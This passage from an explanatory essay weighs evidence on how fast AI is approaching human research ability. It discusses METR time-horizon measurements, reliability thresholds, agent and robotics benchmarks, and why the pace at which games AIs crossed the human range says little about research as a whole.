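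The agents in that comparison are from 2024, and AI has since become much better at long tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI, estimates the length of task that a given AI has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Its original analysis found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. "Time Horizon 1.1" (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. By May 2026, METR had measured a length of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

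These figures describe the length of tasks, not how an AI compares with weak and strong workers on the same task. They also assume a success rate of only 50 percent. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord in which the tasks are about a quarter as long if the AI must succeed 80 percent of the time. An unsupervised worker usually has to be more reliable than that.

Other evidence of slow progress is older or concerns different skills. In early tests on TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company, the best agents completed about 30 percent of the tasks on their own, which probably understates what current models can do. More recently, the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index reports that robots succeed at only 12 percent of real household tasks. Household work lacks exact rules and is hard to practice in large volume, so this lag is what we would expect from the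 comparison with games.

Research tests also leave out much of a researcher's job. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even RE-Bench consists of self-contained, well-defined tasks with quick feedback. Researchers also choose between directions, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for an experiment to finish. An AI could outperform the best people on RE-Bench and still be bad at choosing which experiment to run next.

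*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* nevertheless considers it fairly likely that AI will match the best human researchers within the coming years. It then describes a hypothetical AI workforce equivalent to a hundred thousand expert researchers that could keep growing. The combined output of that many copies could exceed that of the best human teams even if no single copy was better than the best person. A board game has no equivalent, because each side makes only one move per turn however many players it has. The time chess and Go programs took to cross the human range therefore can't show how long AI would take to surpass human research as a whole.
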